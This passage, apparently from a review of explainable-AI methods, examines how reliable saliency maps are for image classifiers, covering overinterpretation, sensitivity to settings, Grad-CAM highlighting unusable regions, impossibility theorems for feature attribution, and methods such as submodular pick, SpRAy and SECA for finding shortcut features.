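Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, meaning that the model finds strong evidence for a class in pixels that show people nothing relevant. Overinterpretation makes naming a concept riskier, because a user who sees bright pixels on a cactus will say "cactus" even if the network needs only a nameless scatter of pixels. Carter and colleagues add that a faithful map of such a network should look like nonsense. A method that favours tidy maps could therefore persuade users that the model works as intended.

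They also argue that the remnants contain real regularities of the dataset. New networks trained only on remnants classified the remnants of test images almost as well as ordinary networks classify full images. Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels got only 50 to 54% right. This argument has a weakness, because the original network's prediction guided the choice of pixels, so the choice itself may reveal the correct class to the new network.

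The remnants are also weak evidence about other networks. A second network of the same design, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified only 25.8% of the first network's remnants correctly. Even if a remnant is sufficient, the network may not depend on those pixels when it is given the whole image. In model A, the cactus is sufficient, but it adds nothing once the wing is visible.

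### Maps that change with the settings

Saliency methods have settings that users often leave at their defaults. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) changed these settings one at a time and compared the resulting maps for 1,735 ImageNet photographs that all their networks classified correctly.

LIME often gave a different map when only the random seed changed, which determines which patches it hides in each copy. Occlusion maps depended on the size of the square. For a tennis ball 84 pixels wide, squares of up to 29 pixels produced a blank map because they hid too little of the ball to lower the score much. For a ball 19 pixels wide, the highlighted area grew with the square until it was larger than the ball. Similarly, a small square could miss a cactus that fills half of the photograph, and a large one could highlight the branch behind the bird's head along with the head itself.

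SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an image, removed some of the real difference between two models along with the noise. Bansal and colleagues compared an ordinary network with a robust one, trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The robust network's plain gradient maps are much cleaner. As the researchers averaged over more noisy copies, the ordinary network's map became up to 1.4 times as similar to the robust network's map.

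Average quality scores can hide these changes. One such score measures how fast the class probability rises as the software adds an image's most important pixels to a blank picture. The dataset average of this score varied 130 times as much when Bansal and colleagues changed LIME's number of patches as when they changed its random seed. A method can thus keep the same average while the map of an individual image changes. Users can guard against this by generating maps with several settings and keeping only the features that appear in all of them.

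Retraining changes maps too. In *Signal or noise?*, networks trained on the same heart traces from different random seeds all performed well, but the correlation between their maps was only about 0.52. A hypothesis about one trained network may not hold for a retrained one, even if the two are equally accurate.

### Bright regions that the network cannot use

Stable maps can still be wrong. Grad-CAM is one of the class activation map (CAM) methods, which add up weighted feature maps. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* (2025), Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau tested these methods on a VGG network that could not use the bottom of the image. They permanently set to zero the connections that carry information from that region to the final layers, so the lowest 54 of the 224 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, could not affect the prediction. The network still classified 66.5% of ImageNet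 test photographs correctly, compared with 71.5% for the same network without this restriction.

The researchers then built images with two objects of the same class, one in the visible part and one in the blind spot. A correct map would be dark in the blind spot. To measure how far each map $\Lambda$ departed from this, they compared its strength there with its strength overall:

$$\mu(\Lambda) = \frac{\lVert \Lambda_{\text{blind spot}} \rVert_2}{\lVert \Lambda \rVert_2},$$

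where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values. A correct map scores 0, and a map with the same value everywhere would score about 0.49. Grad-CAM scored about 0.22 on average. Seven of the eight methods highlighted the blind spot to some extent, and the worst, EigenCAM, scored above 0.5.

The cause lies in Grad-CAM's formula. It computes one weight $\alpha_k^c$ for the whole of feature map $k$, so a strong response at the bottom of the image gets the same weight as one at the top. The later layers may use the response at the top and ignore the one at the bottom. HiResCAM, the only method that scored 0, multiplies each cell by its own derivative,

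$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij},$$

and that derivative is zero wherever the later layers ignore the cell.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues also proved that Grad-CAM can be expected to highlight unused regions in a simple network. The proof covers only the untrained network, but their experiment shows that the fault can survive training in a realistic one. The experiment does not show how much of an ordinary Grad-CAM map is wrong, because ordinary networks have no such blind spot and ordinary photographs rarely have a second object placed in it. A well-known check, in which researchers randomise a network's weights to see whether the map changes, does not rule out this fault, because Grad-CAM passes it.

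### What the impossibility theorems prove

All these failures might seem to call for a better method. Bilodeau and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, no way of reading the map can reliably answer some basic questions about a model. The theorems apply to methods with two properties. A complete method gives importance values $\phi_j$ that add up to the difference between the score of the image $x$ and the score of a baseline $b$, such as a black image:

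$$\sum_j \phi_j = S(x) - S(b).$$

With a linear method, if one model's score is a weighted sum of two other models' scores, its map is the same weighted sum of their maps. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients averages the derivatives along a straight path from the baseline to the image, then multiplies the average by the difference between the image and the baseline.

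The theorems also assume that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition neural networks easily satisfy, and that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood of the image that the user is asking about.

Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises when a feature increases within this neighbourhood. The user may turn the map into a yes or no by any rule. Let the sensitivity be the rule's chance of a correct "yes" and the specificity its chance of a correct "no", each for the least favourable model in the class. Then

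$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1.$$

Someone who ignores the map and says "yes" at random with probability $p$ already reaches $p + (1-p) = 1$.

Two models with a single feature show why. Let $t$ be the amount of cactus in a picture, with $t=0$ at the baseline and $t=1$ in the photograph. The first model's score is $t$. The second's is $1.5t$ up to $t=0.8$ and $2-t$ after that. Both models score 0 at the baseline and 1 on the photograph, so a complete method must give the cactus an importance of 1 in both. But adding a little more cactus to the photograph would raise the first model's score and lower the second's. Positive importance therefore does not imply that more of a feature raises the score. Zero importance does not imply that the model ignores the feature either, since the score can rise and then fall back to its starting value between the baseline and the photograph.

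The result is about the worst case and does not show that SHAP misleads users about most trained networks. Some questions also remain answerable. If a model's score is a weighted sum, the weights show how it behaves everywhere. For small enough changes, the derivative gives the answer by definition. The theorems do not cover occlusion because it is not complete. Its values for model A add up to 0, while the score differs from the baseline by 1. Occlusion can still be unreliable, as the blank map of model A shows.

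Users can also query the model directly by choosing a precise question, making many variants of the image and comparing the model's scores. For the woodpecker, they would edit the cactus out of photographs and check the scores. The answer becomes more reliable with more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods. Their image experiments treat single pixels as features, though, so they are only indirect evidence for questions about whole objects such as a cactus.

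*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, derives another limit from the assumption that equally good models can differ in which of two correlated features matters more. No ranking can then be faithful to each model, stay the same across models, and order every pair of features. The preprint's examples are decision-tree ensembles and a form of linear regression, but the bird data could produce the same conflict if one network relied mainly on the cactus and another, with the same training accuracy, relied mainly on the plumage.

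### The map as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of saliency maps can accept all these results and reply that a map is meant to suggest a hypothesis, which other evidence then has to confirm. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* describes a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The group's high-resolution saliency method, iGOS++, sometimes highlighted printed characters in the corner of the image, while Grad-CAM's coarse map pointed only to the chest area. The researchers then gave the network images with only the character and a blurred chest. It still predicted COVID-19 for some patients, which established that it was using the characters. After the researchers removed such characters from the data, the classifiers did better on new images.

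The reply works well against false alarms. If a map highlights a harmless branch, a practitioner only loses some time on a test that finds nothing. The reply helps less when users skip the test, as most of the practitioners in Balayn and colleagues' 2022 interviews did. It also doesn't help when the map omits the feature that matters. The blank occlusion map of model A would not prompt anyone to test the cactus, and the model would keep calling any bird on a cactus a gila woodpecker.

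## Testing the hypothesis on more images

A practitioner who suspects from one map that the classifier relies on the cactus can check by looking at the maps of other gila woodpecker images. Many practitioners skip this step and rely on what *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of explanation methods for language models, calls anecdotal evidence. How much the additional maps strengthen the evidence depends on their number and, even more, on how the practitioner chose them.

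### How many random images

Suppose that in a fraction $p$ of the class's images, the model relies on something other than the cactus. One random image misses this pattern with probability $1-p$, so $n$ independent random images all miss it with probability

$$(1-p)^n.$$

If $p$ is 5%, ten images miss the pattern with probability $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. To bring that probability below 5%, the practitioner needs

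$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

images. For $p = 5\%$ the right-hand side is 58.4, so 59 images are enough. For small $p$ the number is roughly $3/p$, which means that a pattern in 1% of the class takes about 300 images.

The same formula also works in reverse. Suppose that ten random maps all show the cactus. The largest share of exceptions that would still produce this result 5% of the time solves $(1-p)^{10} = 0.05$, which gives

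$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26.$$

Exceptions may therefore still make up about 26% of the class (a 95% upper bound).

| Random maps, all showing the cactus | Chance of missing a pattern found in 5% of the class | Upper bound on the share of exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 5 | 77% | 45% |
| 10 | 60% | 26% |
| 30 | 21% | 10% |
| 59 | 4.8% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 3% |

If ten randomly chosen maps all highlight the cactus, they support the claim that the model usually relies on it, but not that it always does. If the cactus mattered in only half of the images, all ten maps would highlight it only about once in a thousand tries. If one of the ten maps doesn't highlight the cactus, the 95% upper bound on the share of images where the cactus doesn't matter rises to 39%.

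The formula holds only if the practitioner recognises every exception, but saliency maps are often hard to read. If the practitioner has only a 50% chance of recognising each exception, the probability of missing them all is $(1-p/2)^n$. When exceptions make up 5% of the class, the practitioner then needs 119 images instead of 59.

The practitioner should also draw the images from a collection that resembles the photographs the model will classify in use. A thousand random images from Balayn and colleagues' training set, for example, would include no gila woodpecker without a cactus.

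### When the images are not random

The figures above hold only if every image in the class has the same chance of selection. Practitioners tend to choose images that are misclassified, striking or have easy-to-read maps, and each of these habits distorts the result.

In the made-up test set from earlier, 60 of 100 gila woodpeckers sit on a cactus, and the model misclassifies the other 40. A practitioner who opens ten of the misclassified images finds no cactus in any of them. Using the formula for random images, they would then estimate that at most 26% of the class has a cactus, when the true share is 60%. They can use the errors as a hint that the missing cactus matters, but not to estimate how common cacti are in the class.

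Choosing readable maps is harder to notice as a bias, because it feels like ordinary tidiness. Suppose the model relies on something other than the cactus in 30% of the images. Suppose also that 80% of the cactus maps are easy to read, since a cactus is a large solid object, but only 10% of the other maps are. Among the readable maps, the share of exceptions is then

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} \approx 5\%.$$

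Ten readable maps would all show the cactus 59% of the time, compared with 3% for ten maps chosen at random. Opening more readable maps does not help, because the share of exceptions among them settles at 5%, not at the 30% found among all maps. Choosing striking images causes a similar problem. If a practitioner sorts photographs by the model's confidence and looks at the top ones, the feature the model relies on most will probably be unusually prominent in them.

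A practitioner can avoid biased selection with little effort by choosing the number of images first, having a computer draw them at random, and recording unreadable maps as unclear instead of replacing them. The image that suggested the hypothesis does not count as a test of it.

### Images that could prove the hypothesis wrong

Even a random sample of gila woodpeckers may test the hypothesis poorly. The hypothesis links a feature to a prediction, so each image belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether it has the feature and whether the classifier makes the prediction. The made-up test set has 1,000 photographs of ten species. If no bird of another species sits on a cactus, the counts are as follows.

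| | Model predicts gila woodpecker | Model predicts another species |
|---|---|---|
| Cactus visible | 60 | 0 |
| No cactus visible | 0 | 940 |

The counts perfectly fit both the hypothesis that the model predicts "gila woodpecker" when the image contains a cactus and the hypothesis that the image must also contain the bird. Another 60 photographs of woodpeckers on cacti would not help decide between these hypotheses, since both predict the same answer for them. The top right cell is empty only because the test set has no photograph that could be counted there.

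A photo of a goldfinch on a cactus could test whether a cactus is enough for the model to predict "gila woodpecker". Suppose the model would classify nine in ten such photos as gila woodpeckers if a cactus were enough, and one in ten if it also needed the woodpecker itself. One photo classified as a gila woodpecker then favours the hypothesis that a cactus is enough by 9 to 1, and two independent ones favour it by 81 to 1. If the model classifies the bird as a goldfinch, a cactus is not always enough, and the practitioner has to weaken or drop the hypothesis.

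Photographs of Gila woodpeckers without a cactus test whether the model depends on the cactus. The 40 in this test set are easy to overlook among the 940 photographs at the bottom right. The other 900 show different species without a cactus, and almost any reasonable model would get those right. The 40 woodpeckers are informative because a model that recognised the bird would have classified them correctly. A practitioner therefore has to choose images by what they contain before looking at the predictions.

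The share of "gila woodpecker" predictions made on images with a cactus, $60/(60+0) = 100\%$, is a poor substitute for this test. Every gila woodpecker in Balayn and colleagues' training images has a cactus nearby, so even a model that used only the bird's plumage would reach 100% on them. The useful comparison is between how often the model predicts the class with and without the feature, for the same kind of bird.

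The survey describes a large test of this kind on a language model. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models predict whether one sentence follows from another by checking whether they share the same words. They collected pairs in which the second sentence shares its words with the first but does not follow from it, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor". BERT, a widely used language model, got 17% of these pairs right, compared with 83% on the dataset used to train it. More ordinary pairs would not have exposed the problem. Ribeiro and colleagues applied the same idea to photographs. Their test of whether people notice a faulty classifier included a wolf without snow and a husky with snow.

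### Choosing a few images that differ

Users often have time for only a few explanations, and ten randomly chosen maps may all show similar things. Ribeiro and colleagues designed submodular pick to choose a small, varied set. The user sets a budget $B$, the number of explanations they are willing to read, and the algorithm works in four steps.

It starts by running LIME on every image and collecting the results in an explanation matrix $W$. Each row is an image, each column is a feature, and the entry $W_{ij}$ is the absolute weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of image $i$. Here is a made-up matrix for five photographs, with ones and zeros for simplicity.

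| Photograph | Cactus | Wing | Sky | Feeder | Red crown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm then gives each feature an importance

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_{i} W_{ij}},$$

which is higher for features that help to explain many images. The cactus gets $\sqrt{4} = 2$, the wing and the sky get $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ each, and the feeder and the red crown get 1 each.

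Next comes the coverage of a set of images $V$, which adds up the importance of every feature that appears in at least one of them:

$$c(V) = \sum_{j} \mathbb{1}\big[\text{some } i \in V \text{ has } W_{ij} > 0\big]\, I_j.$$

A feature counts once, however many of the chosen images contain it.

Finally, the algorithm builds the set greedily, at each step adding the image that raises coverage most. Photograph 2 alone covers $2 + 1.41 + 1.41 \approx 4.83$, more than any other. After that, photographs 1, 3 and 4 add nothing, while photograph 5 adds 2. With a budget of two, the user therefore sees photographs 2 and 5, the only one of the ten possible pairs that covers all five features. A random pair would leave out photograph 5 60% of the time.

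Finding the set with the best coverage is impractical for large collections, but greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. This is because coverage is submodular, meaning that adding an image to a set never increases coverage more than adding it to a subset of that set would.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method with people, using the newsgroup posts about atheism and Christianity. Participants recruited online compared two text classifiers. The first relied on words such as "Posting" and scored 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The second, trained on posts with many of the misleading words removed, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Each participant saw explanations of six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world.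 With LIME, 75% chose correctly when the posts were random and 89% when submodular pick had chosen them. Each setting had 100 participants, so the 14-point gain has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 24 points, if the groups were separate.

Choosing the posts with submodular pick also helped people repair a classifier. In another experiment, participants marked words that the weaker classifier should ignore, and the researchers retrained it without those words. Over three rounds, participants removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random posts, and the resulting classifiers were more accurate on the web pages.

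Moving from text to images is difficult because the word "Posting" is the same feature in every post, but a patch of one photograph has no counterpart in the next. The matrix above has a "cactus" column only because someone has already recognised the patches as cacti. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest comparing patches by properties such as colour, but leave this to future work. The method also requires explaining every image before choosing any. LIME took around ten minutes per image on the network they used, so a class of 1,300 photographs would have taken about nine days.

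Unlike random sampling, submodular pick shows which features occur in the explanations but not how often. In the example, it selects one photograph with a cactus and one without, although four of the five have one. The upper bounds from random sampling therefore do not apply to the selected images. Submodular pick also does not search for counterexamples. Once photograph 2 has covered the cactus, a photograph of a goldfinch on a cactus adds no coverage for that feature, even though it might be the best test available.

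### From five images to hundreds

Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, measured how well a feature that people recognise in a few images carries over to more images. Instead of starting from the saliency map of a prediction, they looked at single neurons in the layer just before the class scores. Their network was a robust one, because earlier work suggested that the neurons of such networks often respond to features that people can name. The network multiplies each neuron's activation by a weight and adds up the results to get the class score. The importance of neuron $j$ for class $i$ is therefore

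$$\bar{r}_j(i)\, w_{ij},$$

where $\bar{r}_j(i)$ is the neuron's average activation over images that the network assigns to the class and $w_{ij}$ is its weight. Singla and Feizi took the five most important neurons for each of 232 ImageNet classes, which gave 1,160 pairs of a class and a neuron. They deliberately did not choose neurons by their link to errors, which would have missed shortcuts behind correct predictions.

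For each pair, online workers saw the five images that activated the neuron most, with heatmaps of where it responded. They also saw altered versions of the images that exaggerated the feature, which helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. For example, one heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the neuron responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether the feature belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background, and gave their reasons. By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 features did not belong to the main object. These 160 features came from 93 classes.

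Singla and Feizi checked whether the judgements extended beyond the five images. For each of the 160 spurious features, they took the 65 images with the highest activations, about 5% of the class. Workers compared the heatmaps of the top five with those of the lowest five among the 65. For 152 features, or 95%, the majority said that both groups highlighted the same thing. Using the lowest five was sensible because a feature is most likely to change where the neuron responds least. But workers saw only ten of the 65 images for each feature, and none from the other 95% of the class.

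Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022), in *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, extended the work to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and 5,000 features, and included images further down the ranking. They checked the 260 images with the highest activations, about 20% of each class, by showing workers 15 of them: the five with the lowest activations and ten chosen at random from the rest.

| Kind of feature | Features checked | Same feature throughout, by majority vote |
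|---|---|---|
| Part of the object | 4,370 | 4,216 (96.5%) |
| Spurious | 630 | 547 (86.8%) |
| All | 5,000 | 4,763 (95.3%) |

The figure comparable to the earlier study's 95% is 86.8%, not the overall figure, because the earlier study checked only spurious features. About one in eight spurious features, the kind that matter most to someone looking for shortcuts, failed the wider check, nearly four times the rate for features of the object. The drop from 95% may mean that a feature becomes less consistent further down the ranking. It may also come from the different set of features or from a stricter questionnaire, which asked about odd heatmaps within each group of five as well as differences between groups.

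Each percentage is a share of features, so a feature that passed could still have many exceptions among its 260 images. If the heatmaps for 10% of the images highlighted something else, a random sample of ten would include none of them 35% of the time, and the questionnaire asked about a heatmap only if it differed from at least three others in its group. Both studies used only images of the class, so they filled at most one row of the four-cell comparison. They show that a neuron responds to the same feature across many images, but not that the feature is sufficient or necessary for the prediction.

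Singla and Feizi separately tested how the highlighted regions affected predictions by adding noise to them. An ordinary network classified 95.4% of drakes (male ducks) correctly. Noise over any of the spurious features, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise over parts of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6. This is strong evidence that the network relied on the surroundings in those photographs. But the test used the photographs in which the neurons responded most strongly, so the drop for a random photograph of a drake could be much smaller.

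## Summarising many saliency maps into one account of a class

An ImageNet class has about 1,300 training photographs, and hardly anyone will look at a saliency map for each one. Several methods therefore use software to summarise the maps. One groups maps that look alike. Others count the names that people give to the bright regions, average a map's values over named regions, or measure how much the bright pixels overlap with a region that a person has marked.

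### Grouping maps that look alike

Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, in 2019. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, explain its steps and test it on known shortcuts. SpRAy usually starts from maps made with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which traces the class score back through the network. LRP divides each neuron's share $R_j$ of the score among the neurons $i$ that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions $z_{ij}$:

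$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j.$$

At the end, every pixel has a share, and the shares add up to the class score.

The user generates such a map for every image of the class and may shrink the maps, which speeds up the analysis and can make it more robust. A cactus that sits a few pixels further left in one photograph then falls into the same coarse cell as in another. The software next compares every pair of maps $h_i$ and $h_j$ and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1, for example

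$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ controls how quickly the similarity falls as the maps diverge. It often keeps only each map's nearest neighbours and sets the other similarities to zero. The result is a graph in which each map is a point and similar maps have strong links.

To find groups in the graph, the software computes the matrix $L = I - D^{-1}K$, where $D$ holds each map's total similarity to all maps. An eigenvector of $L$ is a list of numbers, one per map, that $L$ multiplies by a single factor, called the eigenvalue. If the maps formed groups with no links between them, the eigenvalue 0 would occur once for each group. With real maps, these eigenvalues are close to zero, and the user estimates the number of groups by looking for the jump to larger ones.

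Suppose two of four maps highlight the cactus and the other two highlight the bird. The similarity is 0.9 within each pair, 0.1 between the pairs, and 1 between a map and itself. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0.19, 0.95 and 0.95. Only the first two are small, so there are two groups. The eigenvector for 0.19 is $(1, 1, -1, -1)$, which separates the cactus maps from the bird maps. If all four maps had a similarity of 0.9 to each other, the eigenvalues would be 0, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97, which indicates a single group.

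An ordinary clustering algorithm can then group the maps by their values in the first few eigenvectors. Many users also plot the maps as points on a plane, with similar maps close together. SpRAy does not name the clusters, so a person has to look at some maps from each and work out what they have in common.

In the best-known result, Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a classifier predicted "horse" for photographs in Pascal VOC, a labelled collection, from a copyright tag in the corner. Researchers call such a model a Clever Hans predictor, after a horse that seemed to answer arithmetic questions but was using signals unrelated to them. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (Hinns and Martens, 2025) reports that about 20% of the horse training images had the tag. At that rate, 14 randomly chosen maps of those images would include a tagged photograph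 more than 95% of the time, so a patient reader could have found this shortcut without clustering. SpRAy is more useful for identifying which images the shortcut affects.

The tag was also easier for SpRAy to detect because it sat in the corner. Suppose each map has one cell with the value 1 and zeros elsewhere. The squared distance between two maps is 0 if that cell is in the same place in both and 2 otherwise. A tag at the top left is therefore as far from a tag at the bottom right as it is from a horse's head in the middle. Hinns and Martens expect SpRAy to split a moving watermark into several clusters, one for each position, though they did not test this. This limitation applies mainly to pixel maps. Delzer and Bender point out that SpRAy can also cluster relevance scores from deeper layers, whose channels tend to correspond to concepts.

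### How reliably clustering finds a known shortcut

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on five sets of images, each with two classes and a known shortcut. In the "symmetric" versions, they chose 1,000 images so that the shortcut agreed with the class in 98% of them, leaving ten exceptions in each class. In the "asymmetric" versions, the shortcut varied freely in one class and had ten exceptions in the other. They used the fifth set, microscope images of ovarian follicles, unchanged. The networks relied on the shortcuts, as intended. For example, a network trained on coloured squares got 97.5% of the validation images right but only 51.1% of test images in which the shortcut no longer predicted the class.

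SpRAy was used to label each image by whether it had the shortcut feature. The labels for the rarest combinations of class and feature matter most, because those are the images on which the shortcut fails.

| Task | Shortcut | Correct labels among the images SpRAy assigned to the rare combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Dark or bright square (symmetric) | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling or not (symmetric) | Opacity of a watermark | 20% and 58% |
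| Healthy tissue or cancer (asymmetric) | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 82% |
| Early or growing follicle | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |
| Blond or not (both versions) | Gender | No usable labels |

The 20% means that SpRAy put 30 faces into a group that really had ten members, and only six of the 30 belonged there. Someone looking through those 30 to learn what the group had in common would mostly see faces from outside it.

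Even these results took manual work, because automatic clustering almost never gave usable labels. The researchers drew the cluster boundaries by hand on plots of the maps. They tried different network layers, numbers of eigenvectors and kinds of plot, and they knew what they were looking for. They doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge could reproduce the clusters, so the percentages are probably optimistic for everyday use. The look of the maps also didn't predict how well they would cluster. Clear heatmaps of faces often led to poor clusters, while uglier maps of squares led to good ones.

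Some of the failures are also informative. On the tissue images, SpRAy separated out a few pictures with a black bar across them, all from one class, instead of separating the hospitals by colour. On the blond faces, it often grouped the images by background colour. Delzer and Bender count both as failures because they wanted labels for the shortcut they had chosen. A practitioner with no particular shortcut in mind might have wanted to know about the black bar.

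Many methods for correcting a model need these labels. Delzer and Bender compared several such methods by their average accuracy over the four combinations of class and shortcut. On the follicles, the uncorrected network scored 72.5%. One method, RR-ClArC, retrains a network with a penalty for responding to the shortcut. It raised the score to 79.8% with the true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with the labels from SpRAy's clusters.

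The best method overall, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), needs no such labels. It alters each image until the model's prediction changes, and a teacher then checks whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the altered image is added to the training set with its original label. CFKD had the highest average accuracy in six of nine comparisons and reached 94.5% on the symmetric squares. It left the score on the asymmetric tissue images unchanged at 75.4%.

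The comparison favours CFKD somewhat. Its teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, which the other methods never saw. A human teacher would have had to judge 4,000 altered images for each set of 1,000. Bender had also helped develop CFKD. The other methods' scores fluctuated because the researchers chose the final settings on validation sets with only two images for each rare combination.

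### Letting people name the bright regions

Someone still has to interpret each cluster. SECA, the method Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) present in *What do You Mean?*, starts with interpretation. Paid crowd workers name what each map highlights, and the names are then analysed statistically. SECA produced the global list of features that the practitioners in the bird study consulted.

SECA takes a trained model and a random sample of images, and generates a SmoothGrad map for each image. Workers draw boxes around the highlighted areas and label them with a type, such as "cactus", and attributes, such as "green". The software corrects spelling and merges words with similar meanings, such as "tooth" and "teeth". It sometimes merges words wrongly, as when it grouped a lobster's antenna with words for network equipment. SECA then builds a table with a row for each image and a column for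 each concept, and enters a one wherever the image's map highlights that concept. It can add columns for combinations such as "cactus and green" and for absences such as "no cactus".

For the bird study, Balayn and colleagues scored each concept on frequency, correctness and typicality. They calculated each score for the whole dataset and for each predicted class. In a made-up sample of 100 photographs, the model predicts each of the ten species ten times.

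| | Predicted gila woodpecker | Predicted another species | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map highlights a cactus | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Map highlights no cactus | 2 | 88 | 90 |

Suppose that six of the eight birds at the top left really are gila woodpeckers, and that the two at the top right are gila woodpeckers that the model took for hairy woodpeckers. Frequency is the share of images whose map highlights the cactus, and correctness is the share of those images that the model classified correctly. Typicality measures how strongly the concept goes together with the prediction. SECA uses Cramér's V, which for a concept that is either present or absent is

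$$V = \sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{n}}, \qquad \chi^2 = \sum \frac{(O-E)^2}{E}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of images, $O$ is the count in each cell of the table, and $E$ is the count expected if the concept and the prediction were unrelated. V ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Score for "cactus" | Whole dataset | Predicted gila woodpecker |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 10/100 = 10% | 8/10 = 80% |
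| Correctness | 6/10 = 60% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Typicality | 0.80 | 0.78 |

Now suppose the maps highlight a wing in nine of the ten images for every species. The wing has a frequency of 90%, much higher than that of the cactus, but a typicality of 0 because it does not distinguish any species from the others. The wing comes first when a user sorts the list by frequency, but the cactus comes first when they sort by typicality.

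The correctness and typicality scores don't distinguish a shortcut from a legitimate feature, because a shortcut that appears in every image of its class and nowhere else can reach 100% for correctness and 1 for typicality.

A fourth measure, lift, comes from association rules and compares how often the model predicts the class when the concept is present with how often it predicts the class overall. In the example, the lift of the cactus is $0.8/0.1 = 8$. Lift suits rare concepts better than typicality does. If the maps highlighted a feeder in only one photograph, and the model classified that photograph as a gila woodpecker, the feeder would have the highest possible lift, 10, but a typicality of only 0.30.

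The feeder would pass SECA's significance test on the strength of that single photograph. SECA keeps concepts with a chi-square p-value below 0.05, and the feeder's is about 0.003, but the chi-square test is unreliable for such small counts. The exact p-value is 0.10, the probability that one randomly chosen photograph is among the ten predicted gila woodpeckers, so the feeder should not pass.

### What the list inherits from the maps

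In their main tests, Balayn and colleagues planted shortcuts in photographs of pedestrians, which the models had to classify by gender. In one dataset, the dates printed on the images were white for women and yellow for men. SECA gave "yellow" a typicality score of 0.94 and "white" a score of 0.83, and it recovered the planted features in the other datasets too. It could also associate the absence of features with a class. For a model that distinguished ambulances from vans, it associated having neither stripes nor a flashing light with "van", with a typicality score of 0.47.

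A test with lobsters, sharks and tench (a freshwater fish) is less clear. The researchers retrained a network on only these three classes to make it rely on backgrounds, and its list of features then included grass, trees and plates. The original network's list also contains water and white plates, although the researchers state that such features did not matter to that network.

ACE, the comparison method in these tests, uses software to group image patches. It mostly returned colours, such as a grey that could come from a shark or from the water. Human names were more precise, but in these tests the researchers named the highlighted features themselves. When crowd workers named the features for the fish, only 48% of their concepts matched the researchers' own, and their list contained 61% of the researchers' concepts. Much of the mismatch came from vocabulary, since workers wrote "boy head"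 or "woman head" where the researchers had written "human head". The main background features still appeared in the workers' list.

About 300 images were enough to recover nearly all concepts with a typicality above 0.2, and 100 were enough for those above 0.4. The researchers measured this against a list that the same method produced from 400 other images. This comparison shows that the list becomes stable, but it doesn't test whether the list is correct. The researchers tested only tasks with two or three classes.

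SECA cannot correct errors in the saliency maps, however many images it uses. In one pedestrian dataset, "coat" passed the significance test because coats always appeared next to the printed text, and some of the text's highlighting spilled onto them. "Coat" showed up in 13% of the women's images and 2% of the men's. Its typicality of 0.19 made it easy to dismiss, but only because the researchers knew that the text was the shortcut.

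Adding more maps reduces random errors but not systematic ones. If a method such as Grad-CAM highlights a region the network cannot use, and 300 workers draw boxes around that region, the error becomes a frequent concept with a score that makes it look well supported. If the maps leave out the cactus because the wing alone is enough for the prediction, the list leaves it out too. Every method that summarises saliency maps has this weakness, since none of them runs the model on a changed image to check the summary.

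### Averaging over named regions

Hinns and Martens replace the crowd workers with segmentation software, which outlines objects and their parts and names them. Their Segment Attribution Tables (SATs) have one row for each outlined region. For a region $i$, let $M_i$ be a mask that is 1 on the region's pixels and 0 elsewhere, $A$ the saliency map, and $Z_i$ the number of pixels in the region. The row contains the mean saliency

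$$\bar{a}_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{x,y} (M_i)_{x,y}\,A_{x,y}.$$

If the map has negative values, SATs take the absolute value of each region's mean, so positive and negative values within a region can cancel out.

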